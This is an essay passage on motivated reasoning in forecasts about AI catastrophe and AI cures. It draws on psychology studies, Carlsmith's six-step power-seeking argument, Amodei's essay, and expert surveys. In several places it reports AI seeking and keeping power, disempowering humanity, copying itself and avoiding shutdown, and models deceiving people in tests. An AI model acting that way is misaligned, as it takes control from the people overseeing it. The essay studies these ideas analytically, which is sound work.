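Kunda (1990) distinguishes reasoning that aims at accuracy from reasoning that aims at a particular conclusion. People who want to be accurate put more effort into a question and attend to the relevant information more carefully. People who want a certain answer choose the beliefs and methods most likely to produce it. The imagined reader asked good questions about the extinction forecast, but she should also have questioned the forecast of cancer cures.

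### Do people expect what they want?

Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, cite this as an early example of a link between preference and prediction that researchers have since found many times in politics and sport. They argue that the link doesn't prove wishful thinking, because voters may prefer a candidate because he seems likely to win, or may have heard good things about him that affected both their preference and their prediction.

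To test for wishful thinking, an experimenter has to change what people want while keeping the odds the same. In a 1951 study by Marks, children drew from packs of cards after learning what proportion were picture cards. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none expected to if it would lose them a point. Adults showed a much smaller difference in a later version. Across all the proportions, 61% expected the winning cards and 48% expected the losing ones.

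Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of such experiments:

| Events | What people were asked for | Participants | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | A prediction that it will or won't happen | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| Games of chance | A probability or level of confidence | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| More realistic events | A probability | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

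Wanting an outcome makes people substantially more likely to predict it. The odds that they predict it are 2.26 times as high, so if 40% of people predict an outcome they don't want, 60% will predict it when they do want it. But when people had to give a probability for a game of chance, their wishes made no difference on average. A person who knows that half the cards are winners can say "50%" and still guess "winner", since the other guess is no more likely to be right. The effect on predictions seemed to be largest at even odds, though the differences in effect between proportions of winning cards could be due to chance.

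This is a reason to trust people's probabilities about AI more than their flat predictions. Someone who says "AI will cure cancer" may be expressing a hope, and asking for a percentage may bring out a more sober view. The surveys of AI researchers and the expert panel asked for probabilities of the catastrophic outcomes, which should have limited wishful thinking.

However, card games are a poor model of AI, because the players know the odds. The more realistic studies used contests such as dart throwing, and their results were mixed. In two of them, people rated their own team's chances 3% to 10% higher than the other team did. In another, by Klein, participants would win $15 if a particular contestant won. Their wishes affected their estimates only after they learned that the contestant they were judging had won the first round. Perhaps wishes affect estimates only when people have some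 evidence to interpret. There is plenty of ambiguous evidence about AI, so wishes could affect forecasts about it more than they affect guesses about cards.

People may also rein in wishful thinking when they expect that the outcome could soon prove them wrong. Krizan and Windschitl suggest this is one reason predictions show less bias than judgements nobody can check, such as how convincing an argument is. Someone who predicts a cure for most diseases by 2050 won't face that check for decades, and someone who predicts that humanity will survive AI can never be shown to be wrong, because nobody would be left to do it.

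Wanting an outcome can also be a good reason to expect it. A runner who wants to win will train harder and so is more likely to win. Krizan and Windschitl therefore leave out cases in which people can influence the result. The head of an AI company who wants its systems to be safe can likewise spend money on making them safe, but an outsider's wish for safe AI has hardly any effect.

### Experts who forecast futures they like

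Researchers use Delphi studies to forecast new technologies. In these studies, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies and found that participants gave higher probabilities to developments they considered desirable than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones. The differences shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear.

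Kauffeld, Tartler and colleagues (2022), in *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, measured the same link for 35 scenarios about remote work. The 108 participants were experts only in the sense that they worked at least partly from home. They rated how desirable each scenario was, how common it already was in 2021 and how probable it would be in 2030. Desirability and estimated probability for 2030 had a correlation of 0.43. Participants liked the prospect of always being able to join a meeting remotely and gave it an 85% chance, while they hated the prospect of a webcam photographing employees every ten minutes and gave it 27%.

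Wishful thinking is only one explanation. Desirability also correlated with how common participants thought each scenario already was (0.33). Employers may introduce popular arrangements more often than unpopular ones, and if they do, participants could reasonably expect that to continue. Participants also gave a 57% chance to a future they thought very undesirable, in which employees feel they must always be available.

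The same ambiguity would affect a panel on AI. If its members gave cures a higher probability than catastrophe, that might reflect wishful thinking or a reasonable expectation that companies will build what customers want. The six Delphi studies still give a reason to ask panel members how much they want each outcome. Their answers would at least show whether those with the strongest wishes give the most extreme forecasts.

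### The dispute over optimism bias

Many psychologists believe that people are too optimistic about their own lives. They usually test this by asking people how likely they are to suffer some misfortune compared with the average person, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). In a whole population, the answers should average zero, but they usually average less, which researchers have taken as proof of optimism.

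Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, argue that people with no bias at all would produce the same result. They imagine a population who know their own future. About 6% of people in the UK will get lung cancer. Those 6% answer +3, and the other 94%, who know they are safe, cautiously answer −1:

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

The group looks optimistic even though everyone has told the truth. The average could be zero only if those who will get cancer gave an answer nearly 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, but the scale stops at 3.

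A random sample makes the problem worse, because it is more likely to contain too few members of a small minority than too many. If only five people in a sample of 100 will get lung cancer, the average falls to −0.80.

People can also appear optimistic because they misjudge the average risk. They tend to overestimate rare risks, because estimates can't fall below zero and so have more room to err upward than downward. Suppose the people who know their own future think the average person's risk is 15%. Their own risks average 6%, so they will appear optimistic even if the scale they answer on has no limits.

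Researchers can test this explanation with good events. If 6% of students will win a scholarship and every student knows who, the same calculation again gives −0.76, but for a good event that score counts as pessimism. A real optimist would think misfortunes less likely and rare good events more likely, whereas the scale makes both look less likely. Earlier researchers had rarely separated the two explanations, because most of the good events they asked about, such as owning a home or living past eighty, were common.

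Harris and colleagues ran five studies that accounted for these problems and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. Their conclusion applies only to the comparative method, so other methods might still reveal optimism. But the studies remove much of the evidence for the popular idea that people in general believe bad things won't happen to them.

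A 2018 Gallup survey found that most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, but not their own. Most of them could be right on both counts. If AI eliminates a fifth of all jobs, four-fifths of workers will be right to say that theirs is safe, so these answers don't necessarily show denial.

Even if people's optimism about their own lives is real, it does not show how they judge AI catastrophe. Someone can expect to avoid lung cancer while others get it, but no one would survive human extinction. Haselton and Nettle noted that people often think their own lives are improving but their country is getting worse.

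### Warnings that are hard to accept

A warning can be so grim that people respond by doubting it. In a 2011 study, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer had 97 Berkeley students read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after reading the grim ending. Feinberg and Willer argued that a disaster that kills innocent people contradicts the belief that people get what they deserve, and that denying the disaster protects this belief.

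In a second experiment, with 45 people, some participants first unscrambled sentences about justice to bring the idea to mind. Those participants were more sceptical after watching grim videos about warming. Both samples were small, so the finding should be tested in larger studies before anyone bases a communication strategy on it.

The prediction that AI will kill everyone is a purer case of an unwelcome forecast than climate change, since it makes no exception for people who behaved well. But people who attended a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became slightly more worried on average, not more sceptical. However, they heard a full argument, and many were already worried when they arrived. Someone who sees only the book's title on a poster might react differently.

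Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay studied a related reaction they called solution aversion, in which people deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. In one experiment from their 2014 paper, participants all read the same scientific statement about how much global temperatures would rise. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the statement when the text presented government regulation as the solution, and 55% agreed when it presented free-market innovation.

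Campbell and Kay found a similar tendency on the other side of politics. Supporters of strict gun control played down the danger from violent burglars when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* concludes that liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to deny scientific findings that conflict with their attitudes.

People who warn about AI often propose an international halt or strict government control, so a reader who distrusts governments may dismiss the danger in order to reject the remedy. Someone who already wants governments to rein in technology companies has a reason to welcome evidence that AI is dangerous, and may accept it too easily. Enthusiasts often use the promised benefits of AI, such as cures for diseases, to argue against regulation, and a person who dislikes that conclusion may start to doubt the benefits.

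Whether a danger exists doesn't depend on how hard it would be to fix. Readers can therefore test their doubts about a forecast by imagining that the danger had an easy, pleasant solution. If the forecast then seems more believable, their doubts came partly from disliking the solution they had in mind.

### Experiments on judgements of AI

In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a 2018 doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, Meikle asked 639 Americans to rate their agreement with four forecasts about technology on a scale from 1 to 7. Each forecast had a neutral version, a version that added a good consequence, and a version that added a bad one. For example, one neutral forecast was that computers will be far more capable than humans in every way by 2080. The good version added that computers could then solve problems such as world hunger, and the bad version added that they could then govern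 humans.

Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral forecasts, 4.15 for those with a good consequence added and 3.66 for those with a bad one. Adding a consequence can't make a forecast more likely to come true, since the consequence has to happen as well. So agreement should have been lower for both longer versions, unless the added consequence was practically certain, but it fell noticeably only for the bad ones.

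However, the bad consequences may have been less plausible. The good version of another forecast was that passengers will be able to sleep or watch films, which follows almost automatically if all cars drive themselves. The bad version was that people will no longer be allowed to drive, which would require a new law. Meikle also acknowledges that four forecasts are too few to represent everything people might believe about technology.

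In another of the studies, 802 participants chose estimates of how intelligent computers were, compared with either humans or chimpanzees, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then calculated what those estimates implied for 50 years later. A participant who thought humans were 1,000 times as intelligent as computers, and that computers improve by 50% a year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times as intelligent as humans. Agreement with the result averaged 4.29 when the comparison was with humans and 4.54 with chimpanzees. The gap was larger among the 318 participants who had chosen the fastest growth rates (4.31 versus 4.89).

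Meikle's explanation is that people don't want computers to surpass them but don't mind if computers surpass apes. Or people may find it easier to imagine a computer that outdoes a chimpanzee than one that outdoes a person. Doubt that growth of 50% a year can last for half a century, though reasonable, can't easily explain the gap between the two comparisons because it applies equally to both. A later paper by Meikle and Bryan Bonner, described in the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, also concludes that people reject unwelcome implications even when they chose the growth rates themselves.

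The bias in that title is a separate one, a tendency to underestimate how quickly steady percentage growth adds up. In the dissertation, 98% of participants guessed too low when asked what a dollar would grow to after 20 years of 50% growth. Someone who makes this mistake about computers will underestimate the chance of transformative AI, and therefore the chances of both cures and catastrophe.

Meikle's main result seems to contradict the finding by Fessler and colleagues that people believe statements about hazards more readily. The two effects are about the same size, at roughly half a point or a little less on a seven-point scale. But Fessler's participants read two descriptions of the same fact, whereas Meikle's read about different futures. Readers can also act on a warning that a sport is dangerous by avoiding it, while a forecast that computers will govern humans gives them nothing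 to do. If being able to act explains the different results, people should be more willing to believe in an AI danger when they can see a way to prevent it. Nobody appears to have tested this by presenting the same AI forecast with and without a practical response.

The clearest evidence of motivated judgement about AI concerns its present performance. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, showed more than 4,000 Germans tables of invented results and asked which of two methods had done better. One table compared how satisfied people were after applying for parking permits:

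| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| AI | 202 | 41 |

The AI did better here: 83% of its applicants were satisfied, compared with 78% of the clerks'. A reader who looks only at the largest number will choose the clerks. Other participants saw the same figures with the labels swapped, so that the clerks did better, or with labels that mentioned neither AI nor clerks.

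Compared with people who saw neutral labels, people were about 20 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it strongly agreed with their attitude to AI, and over 20 points less likely when it strongly disagreed. Attitudes to AI made no difference with neutral labels, so the gap was not due to people who like AI being better or worse at arithmetic. Hemesath and Tepe found a similar pattern for the safety of self-driving cars. For predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend, an unwelcome answer reduced accuracy, but a welcome one did not improve it.

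Both admirers and opponents of AI misread the tables that contradicted their views. Motivated scepticism therefore favours whichever conclusion a person wants, which varies between people. Most would be relieved to learn that AI is safe, but an artist who hates AI, or a writer who has predicted disaster for twenty years, may welcome bad news about it.

### What each side says about the other's motives

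People who fear AI often point out that its most optimistic advocates make money from it. An investor in AI companies gains if the public expects AI to cure diseases and loses if governments halt development. An engineer who has spent ten years building these systems would find it painful to conclude that the work endangers everyone. Both have reasons to demand stronger evidence for the warnings than for the promises.

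Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of an AI education company, makes the opposite charge in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. According to Ng, large AI companies have used fears about AI to push for rules that would burden their competitors, and some entrepreneurs have used those fears to attract investors, arguing that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. He adds that warnings bring attention, let politicians and companies pose as saviours, and create business for firms that help others comply with regulations. Ng says he has seen people start with mild warnings, become more alarmist after receiving praise, and then keep going because they want to appear consistent.

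Praise could just as easily push an enthusiast to make ever larger promises, but Ng lists no incentives for optimism. Ng does declare an interest as a strong supporter of the AI community and open-source software.

People who work on AI safety also have vested interests, because their grants, jobs and standing depend on others taking the danger seriously. Someone whose friends all share a belief may damage those friendships by giving it up. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster close to the field, argued in a 2023 essay that a small, intelligent community had put a lot of effort into finding arguments for the danger, and that no comparable group had worked as hard on arguments against it. If so, even an impartial reader will find better arguments for the danger than against it, whether or not the danger is real.

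A safety researcher at an AI company has a motive to exaggerate the danger, because their field depends on fear, and a motive to understate it, because their employer builds AI and pays their salary. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could therefore be exaggerated or understated, and we can't tell which from his interests alone.

In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, Josh May argues that AI threatens the income and status of the writers, artists and academics who condemn it, because it makes their skills cheap, and that anxiety and anger lead them to seize on any argument against it, good or bad. A threatened illustrator may nevertheless know more than anyone about what AI is doing to illustrators. Wounded pride gives critics a motive to believe that AI is too weak to replace people, while resentment gives them a motive to believe that it is dangerous. These motives partly conflict,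 and a critic who gives in to both may end up claiming that AI is both useless and unstoppable.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

MacCoun's (1998) review of bias in research cites the sociologist Robert Merton's norm that scientists should judge work by impersonal criteria, not by who did it. An arguer's financial interests don't affect whether the premises are true or whether the conclusion follows, and anyone can check both. Amodei's claim that AI models have deceived people in tests is true or false regardless of what Anthropic gains by publishing it, and others can repeat the tests.

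A speaker's motives matter when the speaker asks to be taken on trust. An estimate such as "10%" given without reasons can't be checked, so its value depends on what the speaker would have said if the truth were different. Suppose an investor would call AI safe 95% of the time if it were safe, and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. Someone who starts with a 10% chance of danger should lower it only to about 9.5% after hearing the investor call AI safe. If the investor calls AI dangerous instead, the figure should rise to about 18%, because the investor is twice as likely to say this if the danger is real.

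That is why warnings from people who build AI impress many listeners. But the calculation assumes that warnings go against the speaker's interest, which Ng denies. If warnings are good for business, the investor might call AI dangerous 60% of the time when it is and 55% of the time when it isn't. Hearing the warning would then raise the figure only from 10% to about 11%. The dispute over motives is therefore about how much weight to give the speakers' word. A suspect motive can lower the value of a warning or a reassurance almost to nothing, but it can't turn either one into evidence for the opposite view.

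An accusation of self-interest is also worth little if it would fit anything the speaker said. A critic who calls it advertising when an AI executive promises cures, and also when one warns of disaster, would have objected whatever the executive said. The critic may still be right, in which case the executive's word is not evidence and only the arguments are left to judge. Ng takes much the same view, writing that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance matter most.

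## How the arguments for each forecast are taken apart

A well-known argument for AI catastrophe is a numbered list of premises with a probability for each, so a critic can pick one premise and argue that its probability should be lower. The best-known argument for AI cures is an essay with no probabilities, and a critic has to work out what its premises are before disputing them.

### Six steps to catastrophe

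*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and can predict what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith's central idea is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system whose goals differ from what its makers intended may try to gain and keep it. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

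| By 2070… | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
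| This drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The two steps at 40% lower the total most. On the step about safe versions, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, but thinks some companies will release risky systems anyway because they are profitable or rivals are doing the same. On the step about losing power, he points out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than losing control of the world.

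Carlsmith warns against relying on the exact figure. The total ranges from about 1% to 40% when he enters low or high values for the premises, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it from about 5% to more than 10%. That is a smaller change of mind than it seems, because if all six premises were equally probable, raising each from 61% to 68% would roughly double the total.

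The numbered form makes the argument easy to check piece by piece. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, includes a table that matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises.

### Six steps to a cure

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives over half of all progress in biology. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his reasons is that a tiny number of researchers make most of them, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Another is that many could have been made sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

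Amodei also lists five limits on how much intelligence can speed things up: the pace of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He therefore raises some of the objections a critic would, but he doesn't say how likely any of these limits is to make the forecast fail.

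Suppose someone predicts that AI will let doctors cure or prevent most diseases within the next ten years. That forecast can also be split into six steps:

| Step | Why it might fail | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives within a few years | Progress could stall | He assumes that it arrives reasonably soon |
| No catastrophe comes first | AI itself could cause one | He describes a world where "everything goes right" |
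| Major discoveries come ten times as often | Data may be missing | Better researchers would have made past discoveries sooner |
| They lead to treatments that work in people | Experiments on animals can take months | Many projects can run at the same time |
| Trials and approval finish in time | Human trials often take years | Drugs that work very well pass faster, as COVID vaccines did in nine months |
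| Most patients receive the treatments | Many countries are poor | Medicines usually reach patients once they exist, though poverty may limit access |

Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole forecast only 26%:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

If a forecast of AI utopia or catastrophe depends on six steps, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is 53%. A reader can therefore find every step likely and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

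The risk of catastrophe makes the cures less likely, but Carlsmith's list has no step that requires the cures to fail, because people could lose control of AI after it has cured most diseases. The catastrophic forecast also has demanding requirements, since every attempt to stop the power-seeking systems has to fail.

Amodei supports some predictions with past trends, which can also be checked. He writes that cancer death rates have fallen about 2% a year for decades and that reductions of 95% or more seem possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take about 148 years. The trend therefore supports his claim that most cancer could disappear in a compressed century, but not the 95% reduction. He also calls a doubling of the human lifespan "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. As he acknowledges,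 that rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, while another doubling would require slowing ageing itself.

### What splitting corrects and what it distorts

In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the chance of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and the typical answer was 0.14%. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations, and the typical answer was 0.47%. But a break in relations has to be at least as likely as a break and an invasion together, because it could happen with or without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

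A detailed story is easier to believe than an outcome stated alone, although every added detail makes it less probable. Amodei includes many details on purpose, because he thinks a concrete vision does more to advance discussion. Some people who warn about AI also tell detailed stories of how it might take over. Splitting a story into steps corrects this error by making readers judge each detail separately.

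Listing the steps an outcome needs makes it seem less likely, but listing the different ways it could happen makes it seem more likely. Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, attributes this second effect to people judging the description of an event rather than the event itself. They asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had various causes. Some students judged natural causes as a whole and gave 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average was 32% as a whole, and the separate averages for accidents, murders and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

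About 92% of deaths were actually natural and 8% unnatural. Unpacking made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones. A longer list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or lead them to give each possibility too much weight.

A debater can use this to make a forecast seem more or less likely. Catastrophe seems more likely to people who have just read a list of engineered viruses, autonomous weapons, attacks on power grids and gradual political takeover, and less likely to people who have just read a list of everything that must go wrong for it to happen. Similarly, a promise to cure cancer, dementia, diabetes and malaria sounds less plausible when it is followed by six stages of testing and delivery. Someone who lists routes to the outcome they expect and obstacles to the one they doubt treats the two unequally, even if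 both lists are accurate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look improbable, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, and he won. One win can't prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so the estimate of his chance of surviving the fourth should be raised, which people often forget to do.

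People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Suppose someone gives a step in an argument an 80% chance, then splits it in two and gives each half 80%. The step's chance falls to 64%, although nothing about the world has changed. To keep it at 80%, they would have to give each half about 89%.

Carlsmith discusses both problems and adds that his conclusion could be true even if some premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Multiplying the probabilities in the forecast of cures also gives too low a figure, because medicine could advance through ordinary research as well.

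As a check, Carlsmith restated his argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reversed the question, asking how likely people are to avoid the catastrophe, and got about 95%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in the original six premises, and warns that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. There is no correct number of steps, but a person comparing two forecasts can at least break both into equally detailed steps.

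### Which past cases count

Instead of following an argument step by step, a forecaster can start from a reference class. Four possible classes give four different answers for AI:

| Past cases | Catastrophe looks… | Vast benefits look… | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed prophecies of doom | Very unlikely | No clear answer | Nobody could record a true prophecy of extinction |
| Species that met a more intelligent one | Likely | Unlikely | They did not design the newcomer |
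| Industrial revolutions | Unlikely | Likely, but slow | There have been very few |
| Overhyped inventions | Unlikely | Unlikely | Someone chose them because they disappointed |

"Failed prophecies" and "overhyped inventions" are bad reference classes because they select cases by their outcome. A fair class would include every prediction of disaster, or every invention that people expected to change the world, regardless of how they turned out. Even a fair class of disaster predictions can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, so it can show how people exaggerate smaller dangers but is little evidence about the largest one.

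Carlsmith also questions the comparison with other species, which holds that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans because humans are more intelligent. He replies that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled what happened to mice. More importantly, AI developers can control much of how they build and train their systems, while chimpanzees did nothing to shape human evolution. Carlsmith still thinks that building agents much more intelligent than people calls for extreme caution.

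Comparing AI to past technologies and comparing it to other species lead to such different forecasts that even a small change in how much a person trusts each comparison can change the result. In an invented example, the record of other species might imply a 50% chance of catastrophe and the record of technologies 0.1%. Someone who gives the species comparison 40% of the weight would then forecast about 20%. With 10% of the weight the forecast would be about 5%, and with 1% it would be about 0.6%.

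### Do unreliable probabilities count against both forecasts?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no past cases are similar enough to human extinction from AI to estimate its probability. Car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, and astronomers can combine observations of small asteroids with physics to estimate how often large ones will hit the Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI forecasters have neither suitable past cases nor a reliable model, so their probabilities are guesses, and governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of those guesses.

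They also argue that a good track record can't make the guesses trustworthy. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under the Brier score, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably which is better. Someone with an excellent record on elections could therefore greatly overestimate rare disasters without anyone being able to tell.

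Most of this also applies to forecasts of vast benefit. There are no close past cases of biology speeding up tenfold within a few years, and Amodei has no tested theory behind his figures. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some scoring rules give an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages forecasters to report the high end of their range. That would also inflate estimates of small chances of utopia.

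Hopeful forecasts have the advantage that people can check a promise of cures by counting new treatments and deaths, although being able to check a forecast in 2036 doesn't make it reliable in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, writing in *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost by restricting AI. They also accept that history can offer qualitative lessons about AI risk, and object only to extracting a probability from it. Their prediction that AI will spread slowly, which is based on past technologies, therefore need not conflict with their claim that extinction has no suitable reference class.

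In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. A footnote suggests they would answer a charge of double standards by pointing to what they call an "asymmetric" burden of evidence. They argue that people use high estimates to justify limiting freedom and must therefore defend them. If anyone used low estimates to justify restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor would want those examined just as closely.

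This is a reasonable principle for deciding what governments may force people to do, but it gives no reason to believe that catastrophe is unlikely. It should also cover promises used to justify burdens on others. If a government overrode a town's objections to a data centre on the grounds that AI will cure cancer, the principle would require it to defend that forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident about that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

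In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a writer who worries about existential risk nonetheless shows some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor. The writer compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are true. Such rules slow agreement but make it more reliable, and the writer fears that loosening them would bring bans on vaccines sooner than good AI laws. The drawback is that agreement can take decades. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, roughly 80 years before scientists reached even a rough consensus, and we may not have that long to agree about AI. Advocates of fast cures could make the same complaint about clinical trials, since patients die while they wait for proof.

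### Eight weeks of argument

If people reject a forecast because they haven't understood the argument for it, a long discussion with the other side should help. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, as a follow-up to its larger 2022 tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents study their disagreement together. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

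| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

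An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Carlsmith's definition is broader, since it can include a world where many people survive but have permanently lost control.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. Both could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their forecasts changed so little. Even the fall from 25% to 20% was partly due to events outside the project. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

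The two groups also agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive, which forecasts of catastrophe and utopia both assume. Dividing each group's final forecast of catastrophe by its forecast for powerful AI gives a rough chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives: about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

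Much of the dispute was about speed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of more intelligent species, such as the loss of large mammals after humans reached their continents. The two groups' forecasts were close when they covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a severe fall in human well-being. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

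The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The worried group cared most about progress in making AI safe, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power, so evidence that settled one group's doubts would often not change the other's views.

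The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations, while the worried participants gave such arguments more weight. This could be a consistent difference in method, or each group could be applying a standard that suits the conclusion it already holds. Giving both groups the six-step argument for cures would help show which. If the difference is one of method, the sceptics should doubt that argument too, and the worried participants should take it seriously.

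The project, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed so strongly, so it can't show how most people would respond. Small shifts may also be normal for this method. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects and found that the projects usually produced a deeper understanding of the problem but seldom a clear winner. It covered only people who had finished a project, so it probably misses the worst disputes.

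### How well critics know the arguments

Most AI researchers have not spent 80 hours on the arguments for danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from machine learning and AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, which Carlsmith's argument depends on. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well.

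Experts who knew the idea better were less inclined to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of shared variation). Answers differed more by familiarity with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

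Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That is plausible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. About a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety. They knew the terms and strongly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated, so they could account for much of the correlation between knowing the research and worrying about AI. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part. An expert may also know an idea without knowing its name, as 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

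Field also gave participants one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. None had a clear effect on their opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but eight weeks of discussion had not changed the forecasters' opinions much either.

The survey tested only one side's knowledge. An AI researcher who expects machines to cure most diseases may never have learned how a clinical trial works or why promising drugs fail in people. Nobody appears to have asked whether researchers who know more about medicine expect fewer cures, though a reader who thinks ignorance explains doubts about danger should want to know whether it also explains optimism about cures.

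### Swapping the outcome

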